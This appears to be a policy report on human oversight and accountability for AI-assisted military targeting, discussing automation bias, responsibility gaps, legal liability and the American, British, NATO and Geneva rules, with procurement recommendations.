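One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without some of the aircraft's usual protections. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and the crew had about four minutes to do it. But the nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became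 valid again and the warning returned, as if the correct move had caused the stall. The controls also didn't show either pilot what the other was doing.

The French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

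Elish traces part of the blame pilots receive to the way regulators certify autopilots. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its specification, so by that standard only the pilot can have failed. An armed force creates the same problem if it accepts a weapon because an operator can abort it, but never tests whether operators abort in time.

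The pilots did make a serious mistake, and Elish does not deny it. She chose a few famous accidents, so her cases can't show how often operators become crumple zones, and she studied American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In a counterexample she gives, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation machine took the blame for its overdoses. The press reported those accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault, and the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients' pain.

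A widely reported strike is more like the air crash, because officials want an explanation within days. In the military cases described earlier, blame often fell on the people most directly involved in firing, such as the Patriot tactical director and the operator who shot down Flight 752.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses a candle to explain how people usually divide responsibility for machines. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. To be responsible, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. An operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do, and a user who switches it on accepts the consequences.

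Machines that learn during use complicate the division of responsibility between operator and programmer. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records which kinds of terrain it crossed easily, then steers into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the rover relied on data it had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that neither person can fairly be held responsible, because neither could have predicted the move. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

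The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon picks a wrong target, the programmer may have warned of that risk, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow therefore considers using such weapons unethical.

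Critics reply that the commander is already responsible for the decision to deploy. A driver who sets off with brakes she knows to be unreliable answers for the crash, although she couldn't have said at which corner they would fail. Commanders can likewise know a risk without being able to predict a particular error. Suppose trials show that 5 percent of a weapon's attacks are wrong, and a commander uses it for 200 attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the attacks is wrong is

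*0.95²⁰⁰ = 0.00004*

He should expect about ten wrongful attacks, even though he can't say which ones they will be.

Matthias concedes part of this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without warning buyers of its dangers. His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. An armed force that freezes its software between updates can at least test the version it will deploy.

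The critics' reply applies only to people who knew about the risk or should have known. If the supplier hid the error rate, the supplier bears much of the responsibility. Recklessly endangering civilians is also a different wrong from killing them on purpose, so a commander may be held responsible for less than the victims' families think the deaths deserve. Still, the reply is convincing for most military systems, because somebody chose to use the system and, with decision-support software, somebody also approved each attack.

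Matthias mentions a "trivial solution" in which a human expert verifies every output and takes responsibility for it. He dismisses it because people build such machines for places that have no expert. Armed forces promise this same solution. If the reviewer has 20 seconds and no access to the evidence, the promise fills the responsibility gap by making the reviewer a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

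In practice, a task is often missing from everyone's job description. In the Minab case, staff had reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, but its supplier disclaimed responsibility for that task.

### One wrongful strike, six posts

Suppose software recommends striking a bus garage that it has misclassified as a drone workshop, and the strike kills eleven mechanics. The table shows what the people in six posts knew and did. All the details are invented.

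| Post | Knew | Decided | Could answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model often mistakes urban garages for workshops | To mention "reduced urban accuracy" in an appendix to the manual | An inadequate warning |
| Data team | The list of civilian sites was 14 months old | To load it without displaying its date | Hiding the list's age |
| Tester | The model got 16 of 40 urban cases wrong | To report one figure, 94 percent correct, for all 400 cases | A misleading average |
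| Buyer | The unit would use the system in cities | To cancel an urban trial and save four months | Buying without evidence for the intended use |
| Commander | The 94 percent figure and the length of the queue | To allow strikes in the city after two-minute reviews | The review time and the choice of setting |
| Reviewer | The label, the score and one image with buses in the yard | To approve | Overlooking or disregarding the buses |

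The tester's average of 94 percent was accurate, since the model got 352 of 360 rural cases and 24 of 40 urban cases right. But the unit used the model in a city, where it was right only 60 percent of the time, and everyone who relied on the report saw the overall average.

If investigators ask only who approved the strike, they will find that the reviewer missed the buses. She should answer for that, but a more careful reviewer would still have faced a system that was wrong about four in ten urban cases, including some with no buses in the yard to notice.

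If investigators instead ask each person for an explanation, the supplier will point to the appendix and the data team will point to its deadline. The tester will say the form had space for only one figure. The buyer will say they trusted the test, the commander that they trusted the purchase, and the reviewer that they trusted the score. Each explanation is accurate, but together they leave nobody accountable for eleven deaths.

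Investigators can avoid both results by asking the same questions about the person in every post. What did this person know, or have a duty to find out? What could they have done differently, and would it probably have prevented the strike? The tester could have added one line to a report, which would have taken far less effort than any other remedy in the table. One person's responsibility also doesn't reduce another's. The commander's decision to allow two-minute reviews doesn't excuse the tester, and both can be fully answerable for what they did.

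### What the law can reach

**State responsibility** means that a country answers for what its armed forces do. A claim must show that the state broke a rule, for example by failing to take feasible precautions before an attack, but it need not show that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. The remedy is usually reparation, such as compensation. State responsibility suits the bus garage case because the decisions of the data team, the tester and the buyer can all count as failures of the same state. But victims can seldom bring a claim, because national courts usually treat foreign states as immune and international courts generally need the state's consent.

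**Individual criminal responsibility** depends on what a person intended and knew. Under the Rome Statute, to which neither the United States nor Israel is a party, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack them. The reviewer believed she was approving a strike on a drone workshop. A factual mistake is a defence if it means she lacked that intention, so her honest belief would probably defeat the charge even if it was careless. The label and score on her screen make it easier for a court to accept that she held that belief.

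Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, or consciously disregarding a serious risk. A reviewer who recognised the buses, suspected the site was a garage and approved anyway could therefore be in more legal danger than one who never opened the image. Military law can partly correct this perverse result by punishing carelessness as a lesser offence, such as dereliction of duty in the United States.

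**Command responsibility** makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If the reviewer made an honest mistake, her commander often isn't liable either, because she committed no war crime that he could have prevented and the law does not treat software as a subordinate capable of crime.

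A prosecutor could still try to show that the commander himself had the necessary intent, for instance by proving that he knew the error rate in urban areas and ordered the strikes anyway. The law is unsettled on whether being nearly certain that some attacks in a series will hit civilians counts as intent in any particular attack.

The strike could therefore be a wrong committed by the state even if no individual committed a crime. An armed force can use discipline, contract penalties and promotion boards to penalize careless decisions that criminal courts cannot punish, so it needs to assign those decisions to named posts beforehand.

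### Whether a human check protects bad systems

A rule that requires human review may help shift blame to the wrong person. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight, mostly for civilian uses such as courts, policing and welfare. He argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies then make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and they move accountability from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

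Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The companies that produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed a careless investigation and noted that a detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use. He argues that leaders can praise the algorithm when things go well and punish its operators when they don't.

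One objection to abolishing review is that it would remove the last check before an attack. In the example at the start, reviewers stopped only about 17 of 100 wrong nominations, but stopping those 17 could save many lives. Green does not propose simply removing the reviewer either. He wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to win public approval before they adopt it.

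The dispute therefore turns on how the promise of review affects what governments buy. Suppose an armed force accepts a system with a 10 percent error rate because it trusts its reviewers, but would have insisted on 5 percent without them. Per 1,000 nominations:

| Arrangement | Wrong nominations | Stopped by review | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system with review | 100 | 17 | 83 |
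| Better system without review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Weaker system without review | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the force bought the weaker system because of the promise of review, that promise caused 33 more wrongful attacks. If the force would have bought that system anyway, review prevented 17. Green's examples show that leaders do use human review to defend doubtful systems, but they don't show how often review changes a purchase, and none comes from a targeting cell.

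An armed force can guard against both outcomes by keeping the reviewer but counting only the benefit of her review that tests have measured when it decides whether to buy the system. The public approval Green proposes is harder to adopt, because much of the evidence would be secret. A legislative committee with access to the test results could partly take the public's place.

### Whether anyone could trace the software's part

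Investigators can divide responsibility fairly only if they can reconstruct the strike. In August 2022 the US Defense Department adopted a plan to reduce, record and investigate harm to civilians, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported on May 13 that the department had mostly completed six or seven objectives by February 2025 (the text and an appendix give different counts) but had fully met none by the deadline.

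Several of the gaps matter for investigations. The Army was building a platform to store reports of civilian harm in a standard format, but users who tested it found it unusable, and the Army then stopped funding it. Most of the regional and other major commands had set up cells to assess harm, but only a few had practised using them. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, had issued an instruction for these cells but left out the minimum standards the plan required, such as a list of questions that every assessment should answer. It had also added common terms for levels of certainty to doctrine, but had not specified how certain intelligence must be before a commander treats a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terms.

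The department's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, answered that it was complying with the law and that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still had full-time staff. He did not accept the need for the compliance plan the inspectors recommended. Both their recommendations were unresolved when the report appeared.

The inspectors finished their fieldwork in September 2025, before the war with Iran, so their findings do not cover Minab. The review also concerns civilian harm in general, and its bearing on AI is an inference. To trace a system's contribution to a wrongful strike, several things must happen:

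*chance of tracing it = chance that someone reports the harm × chance that someone assesses the report × chance that the assessors ask about software × chance that the records survive*

Multiplying invented chances of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 gives 0.06, or 6 strikes in 100. Assessors without a standard list of questions may never ask whether software nominated the target. If they also lack a shared database, they may establish that a missile hit one garage but miss that the same model version mislabelled four garages in a month.

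On the day the review came out, the commander of the Iran war said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The outlet suggests that the abandoned database could have helped. It might have organised the evidence, but the Army never got it working, and somebody would still have had to examine each site.

The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage to civilian protection. According to an analysis on Just Security, many of the review's conclusions match earlier research by CIVIC, a civilian-protection group. The inspectors had interviewed that group, so the agreement is not fully independent. The analysis also reports doubts about the inspector general's political independence, which would be a reason to suspect that the review was too mild.

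The Intercept (2026) has also reported that the Pentagon brought in AI assessments while cutting its civilian-protection staff. If software helps to assess a strike that software nominated, investigators need to know whether the nomination and the assessment relied on the same database. If they did, a garage wrongly listed as a workshop before the strike would still be identified as a workshop in the assessment.

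### Assessment questions

**Which post answers for each decision?** Before it uses the system, the armed force should produce a table like the one for the bus garage, showing which post answers for each of the training data, the list of civilian sites, the test report, the purchase, the area of use, the review time and the approval. An outsider should then describe an invented wrongful strike to each postholder separately and ask who would answer for what. The buyer should halt if nobody answers for a decision, if two people each name the other, or if the contract lets the supplier disclaim errors it knew about and did not disclose.

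**Does the person in each post control what they can be blamed for?** The armed force should show what each person can know and change, and how much time they have. If trained reviewers catch only 20 percent of the errors planted in tests under normal conditions, missing one is weak evidence of negligence. After a real mistake, investigators can give the same file to ten comparable reviewers who don't know the outcome, with the same screen and time limit. If eight of them also approve it, the main cause is probably the system or the working conditions. The answer is disqualifying if a reviewer can be punished for missing something her screen did not show, or if the people who set the review time bear no responsibility.

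**Could an investigator reconstruct what the reviewer saw?** Someone outside the unit should pick an approval at least a month old and try to reproduce the reviewer's screen, including the score, the images and their dates, the available options and the software version. The result should match a recording that observers made at the time. The investigator should also be able to rerun the old version on the old data without the supplier's permission. The buyer should reject a system that can only redraw the file from current data, because the investigator would then see corrected information and wonder how the reviewer could have missed it. The buyer should also halt if the force's procedure for assessing civilian harm does not include checking whether software contributed.

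## What current rules and doctrine require of human oversight

Official texts rarely set a minimum time for human review, so an investigator can trace a wrongful strike to a two-minute review and still find that nobody broke a rule. Most contain only general commitments to human judgement, control or involvement. Such a commitment is worth less if a unit could meet it while one of the seven failures continues.

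A unit whose reviewers approve each nomination after 20 seconds without opening the evidence fully complies with a rule that a human must approve every strike, but not with a rule that reviewers must catch a set share of seeded errors. A text's effect also depends on which systems it covers and who has to obey it. A treaty binds the states that join it, and a directive binds a ministry's staff until the ministry changes it. Doctrine guides commanders, who may depart from it with good reason, and a press statement isn't binding on anyone.

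### Competing terms for human control

Campaigners want "meaningful human control" of weapons. The 2015 *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* compared advocates' statements with weapons already in use and found three essential components of such control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that control is effective.

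The first component rules out approval without review. The second has a gap, because an officer who has only a seven-year-old record may believe she has enough information. None of the three covers the time an operator needs or her freedom to refuse.

The American term, "appropriate levels of human judgment", can cover limits set in advance for situations where nobody could react in time. British policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien of the French defence ministry told AFP that in France a military commander exercises "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the operation (Arab News, *‘A moral red line’?*). France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones.

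A good argument for flexible terms is that no single level of control suits both a missile interceptor and a strike on a family home. But if an armed force alone decides what is appropriate, it can approve whatever arrangement it already has. "Involvement" is the weakest term, because a reviewer who only presses a button is still involved. The choice of term probably matters less than whether somebody has to write down what it means for a particular system, in a form that an outsider could check.

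### The law that covers every attack

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law, including the duty to take feasible precautions, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Its duties cover attacks whatever technology is used, so they also apply when software has only recommended the target.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states the precautions in most detail. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. States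 generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

If a warehouse will still be there tomorrow, it is feasible for reviewers to open the evidence file and ask for a newer photograph. A commander who lets them skip both steps would probably breach the duty. The old rule therefore covers approvals given without reading the evidence, induced time pressure and stale data more directly than most newer texts on AI do.

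Article 57 is weak because a lawyer has to argue each case afterwards, usually without access to the records. The law sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. The duty to cancel an attack applies only if the mistake becomes apparent to someone, so it does little when every file wrongly supports the target. Article 57 also does not protect the career of an analyst who objects.

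### American policy and the 2026 targeting doctrine

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, reviewers must check that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

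The directive's 2023 edition has more practical requirements. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its users intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The last requirement offers some protection against an operator intervening too late, because it works even if nobody is watching.

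But these requirements mostly concern design. A weapon can allow careful judgement when an operator supervises one munition, but a commander can then assign her ten without changing the design. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it covers the missile fired at a building but not a separate program that put the building on a target list.

The Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg later reviewed a copy. The document says that a human initiates actions in current practice. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems.

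The same document instructs the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". This addresses the habit of treating recommendations as commands, but a commander could obey it by reminding staff to be careful. According to the document, AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not supply. It also suggests that AI may corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms, but the passages Bloomberg quotes do not require anyone to check that the platforms are independent.

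When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter, which concerns the future. But even if the statement is accurate, it does not rule out any of the seven failures. The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" was in the loop, and the department decides for itself which decisions are critical.

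A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and Bloomberg's story was published before it. A buyer should check which edition of the directive is in force before relying on the wording above.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command should reach initial operation by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission includes quickly building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. If the number of operators does not grow as fast, each will have more weapons to supervise.

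### British and NATO policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is an internal directive that all ministry staff must apply, from a system's first concept to its disposal. It explicitly covers tools that support decisions, such as those used to plan a course of action. It exempts common office software only where the risk from the resulting material is low, so it would probably apply to a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report.

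Several of its requirements affect what a reviewer knows. Any document or image produced with AI must be labelled as such, so planners who received the report on the Chinese ship's cargo would have known from the start that AI had helped produce it. Where AI gives an operator "advice", staff should identify alternative sources of information, and where those come from, to understand how much the AI may influence the operator's decision. This is a sensible step against automation bias, but it is worded as a "should" where other requirements are a "must", and a unit can identify another source without requiring the reviewer to consult it.

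The directive is strongest on responsibility. It states that the behaviour of an AI system "is not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". Those who govern a system must identify the people responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. This comes close to requiring a table like the one for the bus garage. An organisation that listed only the reviewer would break its own policy.

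Teams must also set out where humans are involved in every agreed context of use, and review this when the context changes. If an army bought software for rural depots and then used it in a city, the team would have to check whether the earlier review still applied. Measures must constrain the system's behaviour, for example by limiting where or when it operates. People of any rank must feel safe to raise problems with an AI system, but this requirement more clearly protects someone who raises a concern in a discussion than an analyst who stops a strike.

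The document also allows teams to tailor requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk. That is realistic for a policy that has to cover both personnel software and missiles, but these exceptions need as much scrutiny as the rules.

The ministry says its ethical principles closely align with those NATO adopted in 2021. NATO's principles cover AI in defence generally, including advisory systems. One principle, governability, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An armed force could satisfy this by providing an off switch, even if operators regularly used it too late. A NATO review board is developing a certification standard, which could be more demanding if it includes tests of the people as well as the software.

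### The Geneva text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts working under it adopted by consensus a "set of elements" for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group left the instrument's legal nature open.

Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result for delegates a few days later, in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise both. They also contain measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people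 can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the requirement for human control but describes the final text as significantly watered down. States including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

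Some of these losses affect oversight directly. An operator who cannot predict what a weapon will do has to work it out in the time she has to veto an attack. If a state does not have to make the weapon's choices traceable, investigators may not be able to reconstruct why it attacked an ambulance. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the final session, called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

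States discussed more detailed measures in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. States were to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" and give users understandable interfaces. They were also to ensure that a weapon could be deactivated in good time "and/or" had a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself, so a weapon that deactivated itself on a timer would comply even if no person could stop it. This may be reasonable for an interceptor, but it made a working veto optional even in the more detailed draft. The draft also didn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise, and it didn't protect an operator who refuses to continue.

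States also disagree about what the final text requires, although they reached consensus on its wording. Hours before adoption, Turkey said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript of that session. Russia told the later meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves. Under those readings, a government could accept the text without changing its practices.

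The ICRC wanted two further provisions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it becomes a protected object once they get off. A tank's status does not change in this way, so an operator's assessment of it is much less likely to be out of date when the weapon arrives. The second provision would therefore prevent many errors caused by outdated information, which a late veto could not be relied on to catch.

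### States for and against binding rules

Delegations took the September text to a review conference in Geneva in November. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. A News reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

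About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Other counts of support measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the convention. The ICRC cites a UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, but does not say in its summary that all of them wanted a binding one.

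Austria argued that states need legal clarity because differing national interpretations could undermine the law. It also argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama joined it in proposing formal negotiations. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument, though it would accept one that combines binding and non-binding parts.

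Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions and believes autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security conditions. Turkey does not want the work to lead to a binding instrument. The United States asked for several more years of technical work, including on how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. France was ready to negotiate but would accept another mandate that everyone could support, and China called for a mandate agreed by consensus.

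Supporters and opponents of a new treaty disagree mainly about whether existing law is specific enough to guide an armed force before an attack. Opponents are right that the law of armed conflict already forbids many of the strikes that supporters fear. But a buyer cannot tell from the phrase "feasible precautions" what a stop button must achieve, and a treaty could specify this. Opponents can fairly reply that a treaty would achieve little if the countries with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

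The content of an oversight rule matters at least as much as its legal force. If a binding rule required human control only in general terms, a state could still claim compliance because an operator was present. A non-binding annex with measured stopping times could be more useful if armed forces copied it into their own directives, but a government could drop it when a war made it inconvenient.

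### Why advisory systems mostly escape

The Geneva text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system by its capability to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, gives the full definition. A decision-support system normally falls outside it because a person approves the attack, regardless of how well that person reviews the file.

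This can apply the stricter rules to the wrong systems. The definition covers an interceptor that fires only at missiles over an empty sea, but not software that recommends hundreds of people for attack if somebody spends 20 seconds approving each one. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda in Geneva was "very narrow" and left out much of AI's growing use in generating targets. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French research institute IFRI asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of rubber-stamping.

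Reluctance to regulate is only one reason for the gap. The convention restricts weapons, and a database is not usually a weapon. The same software may also both rank targets and plan fuel deliveries, which makes it hard to define. States can also argue that a person who approves an attack is already bound by the law of armed conflict. That is true, but the argument depends on the person having made a decision when approving the attack.

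Sari's analysis suggests that the boundary is less firm than it looks. The definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station that supplies useful data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The new phrase could include sensors and analytical software in a loose network, if together they can find and attack a target without a person. Such components might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The chair said that the old and new phrases mean the same thing, and Sari thinks it is unclear whether states intended the wider reading. Even the wider reading would not cover software whose every recommendation a person must approve before an attack.

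It is also unclear how the definition treats lists of targets. Before adoption, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation. By contrast, a weapon that chooses its own targets within a broad category falls under the definition. Suppose software lists 50 trucks, an officer approves the whole list in a minute, and drones then hunt the trucks without further approval. This nominal approval may take the drones outside the definition if it counts as determining the group, but not if "themselves" requires independent judgement. The chair's explanation doesn't settle which reading is correct, and an armed force with many such lists would have an incentive to choose the first.

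A rule could close much of the gap by covering any software that identifies, nominates or ranks targets, whether a person or the software launches the attack. It would not cover weather stations or fuel planning. The British directive shows that a defence ministry can include advisory tools in its policy, although an internal policy is easier to adopt than a treaty because nobody else has to agree to it.

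### The texts compared

The table lists what each text offers against each failure. Few entries rule a failure out. The law of armed conflict comes closest to ruling out unread approvals when there is time to check, and the British directive comes closest to ruling out failures of responsibility. The April doctrine is unpublished, so its column reflects only what Bloomberg reported. The last column uses the December 2025 draft, which negotiators changed before adopting the final text.

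| Failure | Law of armed conflict | US Directive 3000.09 | US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | UK JSP 936 | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Covers advisory software?* | Yes, through the attack | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Approving without review | Unlawful where checking is feasible | Design must allow judgement | Calls for human oversight of AI output | Teams must set out where people are involved | No approval of each target to regulate |
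| Treating recommendations as commands | Duty to verify, with no mention of bias | Interface that operators understand | Warns against over-reliance | Staff should identify alternative sources | Mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" |
| Too many decisions, too little time | More time if waiting is feasible | No minimum review time | Expects a faster tempo | Re-examine human involvement when the context changes | Limit the number of autonomous attacks |
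| Missing, stale or misleading information | Feasible checks on the target | Clear feedback on system status | Suggests that AI compare sources | AI-made products must carry a notice | Understandable interfaces and training |
| No authority or means to refuse | Duty to cancel, but no protection for objectors | Procedures for switching functions off | Nothing reported | People of any rank must feel safe raising problems | Nothing on refusal |
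| Intervening too late | Duty to cancel once the error is apparent | Break off or ask an operator outside set limits | Foresees people monitoring actions that AI starts | Measures must constrain the system | Limits on area and duration, timely deactivation or self-destruction |
| Responsibility on the wrong person or on nobody | States and individuals answer for violations | Users must take appropriate care | Commanders answer for effects and legality | Named people for each contributing factor | People and states remain accountable |

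## Putting the assessment questions into defence acquisition

An armed force can demand more than the law does, because it can refuse to pay for a system that falls short. A contract can set a stopping time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, which no treaty does. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) argues that states can use procurement to turn agreed principles into specifications, duties for suppliers and ways of checking both. The study, written for SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, draws on policy documents, interviews with officials and a closed workshop. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states that are speeding up their purchases of military AI apply those principles.

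### Six phases of a purchase

An assessment question is useful only if someone asks it while the answer can still change what the force buys. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases. The table uses these phases to show one way an army could divide the assessment work when it buys software that nominates buildings as targets.

| Phase | Who asks | Document that records the answer | What can still change |
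|---|---|---|---|
| Assess operational requirements | The commander who will use the system, with legal and intelligence staff | Statement of need | Whether to buy AI at all, and for which targets |
| Specify technical requirements | Requirements staff, future reviewers and testers | List of requirements | Review time, catch rate, number of reviewers |
| Explore suppliers and invite tenders | Contracting officer | Invitation to tender and the suppliers' replies | The evidence each supplier must submit |
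| Evaluate, negotiate and select | Testers independent of the supplier | Test report | The choice of supplier, the screen design, the price |
| Manage contract and delivery | Contracting officer and the commander who accepts delivery | Contract and acceptance certificate | Settings and faults, but a redesign is expensive |
| Review | Somebody outside the programme | Review report | Whether to keep, restrict or replace the system |

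One assessment question is whether refusing a nomination is as easy as accepting it. In the second phase, an officer can settle this with a one-sentence requirement that a rejection take no more clicks or explanation than an approval. In the fourth phase, testers can time both on each supplier's product, and the army can still choose another product. Once the army has signed a contract that doesn't mention rejections, a supplier that has built a long rejection form can charge to remove it.

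The first phase is the cheapest time to decide against a purchase. Goussac and Boulanin want states to ask whether a method without AI could achieve the same aim. If an army's ten reviewers already have a backlog, software that nominates more buildings as targets will lengthen it, and the army might do better to spend the money on reviewers. Suppliers may not point this out. Armed forces increasingly develop their requirements in conversation with industry, and a company whose product nominates 1,000 targets a day has a reason to persuade the army that it needs that many.

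In practice, the phases of buying AI tend to overlap and repeat, because suppliers keep updating their models. Some sell AI as a service and update it continuously through a cloud platform, so there is never a finished product to test. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online marketplace that lists more than 1,000 products and is run by Brave1, a state programme. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but little is known about how the review works. A unit that needs drones next week is unlikely to run its own trial, so whoever admits products to the marketplace would have to ask most of the assessment questions.

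### From "a human shall approve" to a testable requirement

Suppose the army's first draft reads "a human shall approve every strike". A supplier can meet this requirement just by adding an approval button. For better wording, the army could start from *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy by the research centre CNA. The study phrases each risk as a question so that a contracting officer can easily turn it into a "shall statement", the usual form of a contractual requirement. For example, the question of whether a system can recognise a Red Cross symbol becomes a requirement that it shall recognise one.

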